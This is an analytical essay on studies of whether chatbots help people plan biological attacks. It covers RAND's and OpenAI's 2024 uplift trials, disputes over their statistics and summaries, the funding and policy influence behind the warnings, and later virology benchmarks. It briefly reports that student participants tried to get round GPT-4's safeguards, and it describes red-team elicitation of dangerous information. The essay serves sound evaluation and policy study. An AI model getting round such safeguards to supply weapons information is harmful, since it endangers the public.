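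With so few teams, one unusual team can shift the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it received the lowest viability score of the four internet-only teams. Only in that scenario did both LLM teams outscore the internet-only team. In each of the other three, the LLM teams' average was below the internet-only score. If the internet-only team's low score in the fourth scenario had little to do with its tools, RAND's average makes the chatbots look somewhat better than they were.

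Mouton and colleagues considered why the difference was so small. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the design of the exercise may have kept anyone from writing a good plan. Either could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous. Another possible reason is that planning a biological attack is very hard with or without a chatbot, which would fit the rarity of such attacks.

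The time allowance may also have hidden a benefit. A member of one LLM A team said the model "just saves time". If a chatbot lets people find in ten hours what would otherwise take thirty, but each team member has up to 80 hours, the final plans may be equally good with or without it. Gopal and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the danger lay in speed and ease of understanding, which scores for finished plans test only weakly.

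### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, tested GPT-4 with individuals instead of teams. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Each person answered five written questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The OpenAI and RAND studies were not entirely separate, because Gryphon Scientific, which wrote OpenAI's questions, had also supplied RAND with 18 participants and helped design its exercise.

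OpenAI told participants without GPT-4 that using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would disqualify them. A proctor watched the expert participants' screens in person, and staff confiscated their phones. An expert from Gryphon with a doctorate in virology marked the answers against a detailed rubric, and a second expert confirmed the marks. Neither could see which participants had used the model.

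On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness, meaning whether an answer included the details needed for each step, were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or more inventive, and they did not find the tasks easier with it. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the chatbot's long, detailed answers, since a person searching the web may find a detail, think it important and still not write it down.

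OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, with its usual refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error that looked like one, against about 1% of the experts' conversations, and some students spent considerable time trying to get round the safeguards. The experts may have gained more because they knew better what to ask, or simply because their model rarely refused, and OpenAI's design cannot separate these explanations. Nor does it show what a student could do with a model that never refuses, which is the situation Gopal and colleagues feared would arise once a developer publishes a model's weights.

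The students in OpenAI's study were not typical beginners. They were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from their scores. The study may also have understated the model's usefulness, because GPT-4 could not browse the web or run other tools, and participants could ignore it, as a few did. The five-hour limit was probably a smaller problem, since 98 of the 100 participants finished in time.

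### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI reported that none of the differences it measured was statistically significant, but noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Much of the argument about the study is about this footnote.

When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% significance level still gives a false positive one time in twenty. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To limit this risk, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of ten tests must reach 0.5%. OpenAI compared its groups on five measures, for five tasks, in two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, each difference had to reach 0.1% to count as statistically significant.

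This correction reduces statistical power. OpenAI tested only for improvement. With 25 people in each group, such a test without the correction has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). At a threshold of 0.1%, the improvement would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected (own calculation). OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It had kept the sample small partly to limit the number of people who learned about biological threats.

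Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He said the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one happens to succeed. OpenAI, he argued, had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test of that question needs no correction. He thought the mistake was probably innocent but led the company to under-report a risk. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical tests, although its appendix lists them.

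The correction has a reasonable defence. OpenAI measured several things, and a researcher who may choose the main test after seeing the results can usually find one that succeeds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that tests 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups without correction, which should be expected to produce at least one spurious finding even if AI has no effect. The usual way to settle which test is the main one is to name it publicly before collecting the data. Nobody can settle it now, even though total accuracy looks like the obvious choice once its result is known. Marcus himself asked for a new study with more experts and a single test announced in advance.

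Some of his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the five results weren't independent, because the same 25 people in each group did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would probably lead on all five. Marcus also described experts with GPT-4 as four times as likely to succeed on one task, because four of the 25 with it scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 would have reached that score anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six (own calculation).

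Even so, Marcus was right that the study did not support much reassurance. Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts, which suggests a modest real improvement in the experts' written answers. Its size is uncertain. Small studies that detect an effect tend to exaggerate it, as *Principles and Guidelines* warns, so the true gain may be below 0.88. OpenAI similarly wrote that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and that the company did not know how much such an increase would matter.

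OpenAI also accepted the general point behind the criticism, that ordinary statistical practice is designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers plan for 95% power, report p-values both with and without the correction, and use an equivalence test before they claim that a model is safe. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be harmless and then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Applied to the upper end of RAND's results, the test would support the claim that the chatbots added less than one point to the average plan, but not the claim that they added less than half a point (own calculation). Neither RAND nor OpenAI could say how many points are harmless, which the test requires.

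### Plans and information

Walsh (2024) reviewed both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March and concluded that they should guide further research rather than settle the matter. He objected mainly that the researchers had measured parts of the problem but described their results as if they had measured more. RAND tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI tested whether they could find information. OpenAI summarised its result as a finding about accuracy in "biological threat creation", although no participant created anything.

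This distinction helps to explain why the scores moved in different directions. An open-ended plan requires judgement about which agent, target and method suit each other, and a fluent chatbot may contribute little to that. OpenAI's questions had correct answers, which a chatbot that has read the literature can often supply. OpenAI listed further differences from RAND's study that might account for its higher scores, including a version of GPT-4 without refusals, a larger sample, another scoring method and sessions of a few hours rather than weeks. Several of these changed at once, so the studies cannot show which mattered most. RAND might well have missed an effect like the one OpenAI saw, because an improvement of 0.88 points is smaller than the one-point change that RAND's sample could detect, although the two scales are not equivalent.

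Walsh also saw problems with how the studies turned text into numbers. Two of RAND's plans could receive the same low score for different reasons, and those reasons might show where attackers get stuck. In OpenAI's rubric, a participant who missed an early step also lost the points for later steps in the same category, so someone who knew most of a procedure could score almost as badly as someone who knew none of it. If GPT-4 helped people only with the later steps, the accuracy scores might not show it.

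Walsh got two details wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, but the company based each task on a different process and agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. He also wrote that RAND's top-scoring team was adept at reading the academic literature about language models, but Mouton and colleagues were describing the team's reading in biology. Neither mistake undermines his main objection, but the second matters to anyone who cites that team, because his description makes its success appear to come from expertise in AI.

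The two studies had different strengths partly because of who ran them. As Walsh noted, a company that tests its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, but outsiders such as RAND do not automatically have access to unreleased versions. OpenAI could give the experts a version of GPT-4 without refusals. RAND's researchers studied chatbots with safeguards in place and said they had not examined retrained models or models without guardrails.

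### How the results were summarised

RAND stated its findings more strongly in the list of key findings on the first page than in the full report's conclusions. In the conclusions, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The list begins with the claim that planning a biological attack lies beyond the capability frontier of LLMs. It then gives the measured result, that there was no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without an LLM, and includes the important reservation that the researchers had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task was. In the published abstract, Mouton and colleagues are careful to say that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an attack.

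The public versions left out any mention of measurement. RAND's newsletter of 25 January 2024 included an item titled *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, which stated that LLMs "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". It added that the results suggested that today's models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. The news site DailyAI gave a similar title for the results: "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack".

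Walsh thought that the claim of no increased risk might overstate what RAND had found, since the researchers had tested only planning. The criticism is fair, because the risk of an attack also depends on laboratory work, which the exercise left out. The sample was also small, and a null result from twelve plans cannot show that the models are incapable of helping. When RAND reported these reassuring findings in its newsletter, it said that research should continue as the technology evolves, but it left out the small sample and the limit to planning. It had been more careful three months earlier, when its findings were worrying, and had told newsletter readers that it remained to be seen whether existing models posed a new level of threat.

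The key findings are easier to defend than the newsletter because they also draw on the chat logs, which showed refusals, inaccurate answers and time lost to checking. Whatever the p-value, these problems are evidence that the models were poor assistants. But the evidence covers only two unnamed models under the conditions of the exercise, a limit the newsletter also leaves out.

A smaller flaw in OpenAI's summary is its claim that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The study found a mild improvement on average, but it could detect only very large effects, so it was badly suited to setting an upper limit. With a sample of that size, the true effect could have been larger.

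### Which claims the studies bear on

Both studies mainly address whether the models of 2023 already gave attackers meaningful help. RAND's results make it unlikely that the chatbots it tested, with their safeguards on, greatly improved the plans of capable teams. OpenAI's results suggest that a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests gave trained biologists some help with written questions. Neither study supports the claim that chatbots were already transforming what attackers could do in 2023. They also didn't show that chatbots gave no help, though some critics of the warnings later used them as if they had.

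The studies provide much less evidence about later models. Mouton and colleagues could not tell whether the task was just beyond what LLMs could do or would always remain out of reach, and OpenAI thought future systems might give malicious people sizable help. The reasons for the poor results are more informative than the scores. Some of RAND's teams struggled because a model refused, invented things or answered slowly, and developers were already working on accuracy and speed. None of these problems would be a lasting obstacle for a better or less restricted model. The judgement needed to fit a plan together might be, but RAND's logs could not show how much of the difficulty came from that.

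The studies weaken the case for governments to take emergency measures against the chatbots of 2023, but they barely affect the case for preparing. RAND's study is less relevant than OpenAI's to the dispute over open models, because it tested chatbots that still had their safeguards. OpenAI's experts had something closer to an unrestricted model, but they were professional biologists, and the debate is largely about people with less training.

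Both studies tested models that are now outdated. OpenAI used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and RAND used two models available that summer. Later models have been tested in larger trials, with different results on written tasks. In December 2025, RAND published a paper by different researchers, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey did not rerun the 2024 exercise, so their conclusion does not overturn its result. Both can be correct, because they describe models more than two years apart.

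## Did institutional standing carry the warnings further than their evidence?

The null results of January 2024 gave critics figures to cite, but their main complaint, about authority, was older. They argue that by late 2023 nobody had shown that chatbots help attackers more than the internet does, and that institutions and policy writers made thin evidence look solid by citing one another. In the critics' account, governments then acted because of who was speaking, and better studies later showed that the danger was small. Some add that one foundation's money explains why so many organisations delivered the same message. The evidence is good for the claims about circular citation and the missing comparison with the internet, and weaker for the others.

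### The footnotes of one policy paper

In 2023, 1a3orn checked the citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn treated it as a fair sample of the field because four people who work on AI policy had praised it, but a reader pointed out that all four were its co-authors. 1a3orn also described the paper as an argument for a ban, but it concluded only that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. In a footnote, the co-authors said they did not claim that existing models were already too risky.

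1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence meant to justify restricting open models. Under the principle of substitution, the evidence must show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. Anyone can learn how to make gunpowder from an encyclopedia, so there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining it. Under the blocker principle, the evidence must show that a lack of information is a significant part of what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium, not physics textbooks.

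Both tests are sensible but need some care. A chatbot that assembles in an hour what would take a week of reading supplies no new information, but it may change who succeeds, so applying the substitution test requires an uplift study with an internet-only control. To illustrate the blocker principle, 1a3orn imagined that knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty, so a chatbot could remove only 0.1%. That is right if difficulty means total effort. If it means the chance of failing at each of several stages, the chances of passing each stage multiply, so a chatbot that doubled the chance of planning correctly would double the chance of overall success, however hard the other stages were.

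None of the citations passed both tests. 1a3orn thought the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic. Biosecurity experts working with the company had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was small at the time but would probably be large within two or three years. It published these conclusions but not the data, so outsiders could not tell how it had made the comparison or what "small" meant.

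For biology research from outside the companies, the co-authors relied on Sandbrink's essay, which called the risks largely speculative, and on the one-hour MIT class exercise, which had no internet-only control. They cited the exercise twice, and Sandbrink had also cited it, as had writers at the Center for AI Safety and at Helena, a think tank. Such repetition can mislead even a careful reader. If a reader starts out undecided about a danger and thinks a competent institution is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it is not, five independent warnings would move the odds from 1:1 to 2⁵:1, or 32:1, a 97% probability. If all five rest on the same exercise, the odds should move only to 2:1, or 67%.

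Some of the same people also contributed to several of the warnings. NTI interviewed Sandbrink; Kevin Esvelt, who helped conceive both MIT studies; Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive; and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked on both the RAND and OpenAI studies. Such overlaps are normal in a small field, and NTI published the names. Still, a senator who heard from NTI, RAND and the MIT researchers that autumn was hearing fewer independent opinions than it seemed.

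One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted that 1a3orn had made valid criticisms of the biological literature the paper cited and of how strongly it had put the case. But 1a3orn checked only one paper, which is not enough to show how common such footnotes were.

### What the open-model researchers conceded

1a3orn made the same complaint about the later study by Gopal and colleagues, which also had no internet-only control. One of its authors replied online that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one but decided against it. The author agreed that the study did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. In another reply, an author said the model had probably helped more than a search engine would have, but was "quite uncertain" how its usefulness for planning weighed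 against the false details it gave, and said a controlled study like RAND's could help.

They were still concerned about future models. One author argued that 1a3orn had misunderstood why chatbots are useful. The information may already be in journals, the author wrote, but a good model can explain it and answer follow-up questions like a cheap expert tutor. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that LLMs would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who refused would have to explain why weapons research was different.

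This is a good argument against the view that chatbots will never matter to biology, but 1a3orn did not quite hold that view. 1a3orn answered that general help with laboratory work is like the help a spreadsheet gives, which speeds up medicine as well as misuse. Most questions about technique are innocent, so closed models answer them too, and restricting only open models would leave most of the tutoring available. 1a3orn also thought that the compulsory insurance Gopal and colleagues had proposed would amount to a ban, because few people would have released free software in 1995 if they had needed to insure against catastrophe.

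Another critic asked why anyone would run a small, uncontrolled experiment on a current model if the real concern was future ones. One of the researchers had already told 1a3orn that the team could perhaps have made the same case without the experiment, but that the point about non-experts was often less clear to a wider audience, such as policymakers. By this account, the experiment was partly a demonstration for people who would not be persuaded by reasoning alone. Yet Gopal and colleagues' abstract presented the forecast as something their results suggested, so a policymaker would reasonably have taken it for a finding.

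1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the policy paper's distinction between current and future models, but added that its co-authors recommended acting soon even though their factual claims were about models that might be far off.

A SecureBio employee offered a different defence, writing that people who work on biological risk often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, and that their views make more sense once outsiders know this. He added that this secrecy makes mistakes hard to find, because someone can misread a secret example and never be corrected. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be above reproach in everything it makes public, and should pay trusted opponents to examine what it keeps secret.

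Institutional standing matters most when an institution says it cannot publish its evidence, because the public then has only its reputation to go on. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of how someone might cause a pandemic, but it cannot excuse a missing control group. RAND and OpenAI both ran controlled comparisons and published the scores without revealing any attack plans.

### ITIF and the "about-face"

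In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took the null results as a warning against premature regulation. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* described an "about-face" by scientists, academics and technology companies on chatbots and biological weapons. It said experts had studied the matter more closely and concluded that LLMs do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out an attack. ITIF called a ban on open-source models an overreaction that would have stifled innovation.

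To show how alarmed people had been, ITIF quoted NTI's statement that "experts broadly agree" that these capabilities "will enable a wide range of users to engineer biology" and are likely to pose some biosecurity risks. The quotation is accurate, but in the sentence before it, NTI says that experts disagree about the level of risk and about which tools pose the most. A few lines later, NTI lists the barriers that would remain. By "these capabilities", NTI meant design tools and laboratory automation as well as LLMs. ITIF quoted the statement in a passage about LLMs, directly after the phrase "horrifyingly easy" from a Vox headline. A reader would conclude that NTI had predicted easy bioterrorism by chatbot and that RAND had then refuted it. But RAND did not test design tools or automation, and its results are compatible with NTI's actual claim that there would be some risk of uncertain size.

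ITIF also left a qualifier out of a reassuring finding. It quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, as finding that LLMs do not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. Peppin and colleagues quote the same sentence with its opening words, "At this time". Without those words, a judgement about the models of January 2024 becomes a general one. ITIF's other main source was RAND, which it quoted as concluding that current LLMs "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh had questioned that wording a month earlier because RAND had tested only planning. In this case, a respected institution's name lent weight to a reassurance that went further than its evidence.

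The "about-face" was also smaller than ITIF suggested. Mouton and colleagues had left the question open in October 2023 and reported a result three months later, although ITIF was right that the tone of RAND's public summaries had changed. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that the shortcomings of current LLMs did not "preclude the possibility" that later ones could help. ITIF wrote that opinion had "solidified", but in December 2025 Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argued the opposite about newer models.

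ITIF's policy argument has more merit than its account of the evidence. It favoured biosecurity rules that do not depend on the technology an attacker uses, and such rules would be useful whatever chatbots can do. NTI had recommended some of them, including legally required checks on DNA orders. But ITIF had no evidence that any early proposal had stifled innovation, because Congress had not enacted one. It also wrote that some experts had called for a complete ban on open-source LLMs, but Gopal and colleagues and the Centre for the Governance of AI had both asked for less.

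### The literature review of December 2024

Peppin and colleagues made the most careful version of the critics' case. They asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk, and a reliable way to test it. For LLMs, they found four red-team studies, by MIT researchers, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the MIT study did not include a comparison with the internet. Gryphon Scientific had worked on the other three, so even the better studies were not wholly independent. Peppin and colleagues also noticed that AI safety researchers and established specialists in managing biological risk rarely cited each other's work.

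Their main objection was that information is only an early stage of an attack, and they knew of no study linking better information to success in the later stages. They also argued that even the best protein models often perform worse than laboratory measurements in drug design, and that scarce and expensive data would make progress in biological design tools slow and hard to predict. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain of steps and concentrate on models built for biology. They objected to policymakers requiring tests that lack a sound method.

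Peppin and colleagues' review is right that the studies' methods were weak, but it is too reassuring. According to the caption of its summary table, every study that included a comparison with the internet found "a non-significant increase in risk". However, the same table lists Anthropic's result as a minor uplift of unclear significance, and RAND's teams with chatbots scored slightly lower than those without. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current LLMs do not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and conduct an attack. The studies could not settle that question, because RAND's could have missed a moderate benefit and OpenAI's could detect only very large ones.

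Peppin and colleagues also left newer, less comforting evidence out of the table. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, though it still rated the risk as limited because novices would need hands-on skills that the model could not supply. Peppin and colleagues mention this under other possible threats. Unlike ITIF, they warned readers against using their findings to dismiss the danger, and described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". The MIT researchers had said much the same about current models, so by the end of 2024 the two sides disagreed mostly about the forecast and about what governments should do in the meantime.

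### How the claims reached governments

If institutional standing carried the warnings further than their evidence, warnings from biosecurity bodies should have come before government action and influenced it. The order of events in 2023 only partly supports this.

| Date in 2023 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Jeff Alstott, RAND | Sent a licensing proposal for advanced AI to outside groups, saying about 40 congressional staff had seen it |
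| May | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Called for rules on models that could help create new biological agents |
| June | Soice and colleagues, MIT | Released the paper on the class exercise |
| July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Told senators that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack |
| September | Jeff Alstott, RAND | Testified to a Senate panel on catastrophic AI risks, especially biological ones |
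| 16 October | Mouton and colleagues, RAND | Published preliminary findings |
| 30 October | NTI and President Biden | Published a report and signed the executive order on AI, respectively |
| 1–2 November | British government | Hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The heads of two AI companies had thus raised biological weapons in Congress before either RAND or NTI published its findings. Amodei's specific forecast of the "next few years" also matched unpublished work Anthropic had done. NTI's report came out on the day of Biden's order, too late to shape it. NTI had interviewed a White House biosecurity official, so its research may have reached the White House earlier, but nobody has documented what came of that conversation.

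The order covered far more than biology, including competition, privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Biden made biological threats one focus of model testing and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ computing operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models). Peppin and colleagues doubted that such thresholds would work, because smaller models sometimes match larger ones and a developer could easily adjust the share of biological data to avoid the definition.

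The clearest sign of a think tank's influence is that RAND staff reportedly helped draft the order's reporting requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises the Politico report from December 2023, which relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to the news digest Best of AI. The conservative site Liberty Nation quotes the researcher's accusation that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" and had therefore become an "influence operation". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it. RAND later said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order. In 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND to ask about its part in the drafting.

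If Politico's account is right, RAND influenced the order considerably, but its claims about biology may not have. The reporting requirements applied to powerful AI systems of every kind, and people can want such requirements because they worry about cyberattacks or losing control of the systems. Alstott's licensing proposal was circulating six months before RAND published any findings on chatbots and biological attacks. Those findings cannot have been the reason for the proposal, although they may have made it easier to promote.

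Testimony is a better example of the influence of institutional standing. After the September hearing, Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND had not yet published even its preliminary findings. Romney was responding to expert judgement, which hearings are meant to provide, but he had no controlled study to compare it with.

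Biological risk was also on the agenda at Bletchley Park and at the next summit in Seoul, and European legislators mentioned it in the EU's AI Act as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI. NTI's report cannot be the reason the Bletchley summit took place, because the British government had announced the summit in June and the report was published two days before it opened.

The warnings did not produce a ban on open models, the outcome that worried the critics most. Biden asked for a report on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights, and the Commerce Department agency that wrote it concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. The agency relied on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. This comparison, which had been missing in 2023, is close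 to 1a3orn's principle of substitution.

Developers and biosecurity institutions were also hard to separate. Anthropic had made its forecast with the help of biosecurity experts, and in September 2023 Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic while he was running RAND. The developers did more to bring the subject before Congress, and they held the only private test data. The biosecurity institutions gave the concern credibility, and RAND helped write policy. Nobody can work out from the public record how much would have changed if the institutions had kept quiet.

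### Open Philanthropy's money

Critics also say the institutions' agreement was bought. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and gives great weight to catastrophic risks. In spring 2023 the foundation gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It had also set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

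1a3orn had traced similar grants behind the biological literature, including about $1.4 million to SecureBio, $77,000 to Sandbrink and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted honest answers and received badly designed studies, or might have wanted footnotes for a conclusion it had already reached, but allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

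The foundation also had links to companies that stood to gain from regulation. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that compulsory licences would entrench the few companies able to afford them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, replied that such rules would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most and so help smaller rivals. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

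RAND said that strict rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity.

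On 14 December 2023 three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute, about how it would award research money. The Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the signatories. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* summarises their complaint that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and lacked rigorous criticism. NIST had told committee staff that it planned to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. Two people familiar with the plan said that one of the groups was RAND.

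In their footnotes, the legislators cited a RAND report on biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. In a later version of the article, a RAND spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresentation. If the report was the preliminary study from October, it was not a strong example, because Mouton and colleagues had said plainly what they had not yet found out. But the complaint about self-reference matches what 1a3orn had found in the policy paper's footnotes.

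The funding charge is better judged by what grantees published than by how much money they received. 1a3orn had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for research that would give the same result whatever the facts were. In January 2024 RAND, which had accepted more than $15 million from the foundation the previous year, published the best-known null result in the field. One reader also pointed 1a3orn to foundation-funded research that concluded AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. The fellowships did not reliably produce agreement either. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff when its leaders criticised RAND. Another fellow worked for Senator Todd Young, mainly on his role in the biotechnology commission that ITIF later quoted as reassurance.

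These cases count against the idea that the foundation dictated results, but money can affect a debate without changing anyone's mind. As the Washington Examiner noted, donors often support people who already agree with them, which makes the donors' preferences more prominent in policy discussions. If a foundation funds mainly people who are already worried, policymakers will hear many sincere warnings whether or not the danger is large, so the number of warnings will be weak evidence of its size. In the earlier example, each warning would then barely change the odds. Counting studies that could have come out either way, as RAND's could, would avoid this problem.

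Funding is also sometimes hard to trace. In its 2023 report, NTI thanked Fidelity Charitable, whose accounts let donors give without being publicly named, so the acknowledgement doesn't reveal whose money it was.

### Interests on the other side

The critics have interests too. ITIF counts technology companies among its supporters, and its article argued against regulating their products. Four of the 13 people who wrote the December 2024 review, including the first and last named, worked at Cohere or its research arm or at Mistral. These companies publish the weights of some of their models and would lose from restrictions on doing so. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order on AI in May 2026. That dispute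 was not about biology, but it shows that not all the financial interests in AI policy favour alarm.

The critics' interests do not make them wrong. Interests matter most when outsiders must take a claim on trust. Anthropic's forecast, for example, rests on private tests, so the company's stake in regulation is a good reason to ask for the data. Interests matter much less when anyone can check the claim. Readers can check whether the MIT exercise had a control group, regardless of who funded the exercise or whether Cohere employed one of its critics. They can also see that ITIF's quotation of the commission's sentence omits the words "At this time". 1a3orn writes under a pseudonym, so readers cannot examine the blogger's finances, but they can follow the citations.

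## What have later tests of AI models shown?

From 2025, researchers tested much stronger models than those RAND and OpenAI had used in 2024, and got different results on written tasks. Models outscored most specialists on hard questions about laboratory work, and people with a model did far better than people with only the internet. But when Anthropic asked biologists without weapons expertise to write complete protocols and attack plans with a model's help, everything they submitted had serious flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, but neither said a test had demonstrated one.

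### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Its questions describe problems in complex virology procedures, often with an image, and SecureBio tried to make the answers impossible to find online. The test-taker sees between four and ten statements and must pick out all the true ones, so blind guessing succeeds at most one time in sixteen. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed this and other tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of them.

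The 94% is o3's ranking against the experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, whereas a virologist with a real problem can spend days on it and ask someone who has seen it before. Still, o3's result was far better than what chatbots had managed in 2023, when participants in Gopal and colleagues' study lost much of their time to facts the model had invented.

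Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than the two other benchmarks that developers used most. They thought many questions in one resembled a science quiz. Part of the other tests whether models can find errors deliberately inserted into published procedures, but an attacker could read the correct original.

Scores on the virology test have continued to rise, as these averages show. The novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the Claude models' scores come from system cards (safety documents that accompany a new model) that Anthropic published in April 2026 and on 1 September 2026.

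| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists with the internet only | 22.1% |
| Novices with the internet and LLMs of 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, April 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone, September 2026 | 58% |

The last two figures are practically the same. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, the scores of two other models moved by three or four points, one up and one down, although the models had not changed. The test still separates models from people, but it is no longer much use for telling which recent Claude model knows more virology.

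### Benchmarks that stop measuring

In November 2025 RAND published a broader comparison by Dev, Teague and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. It found that leading models approached or exceeded expert performance on tests of biological knowledge. This does not conflict with RAND's null result of 2024, which concerned the plans people wrote with help from models.

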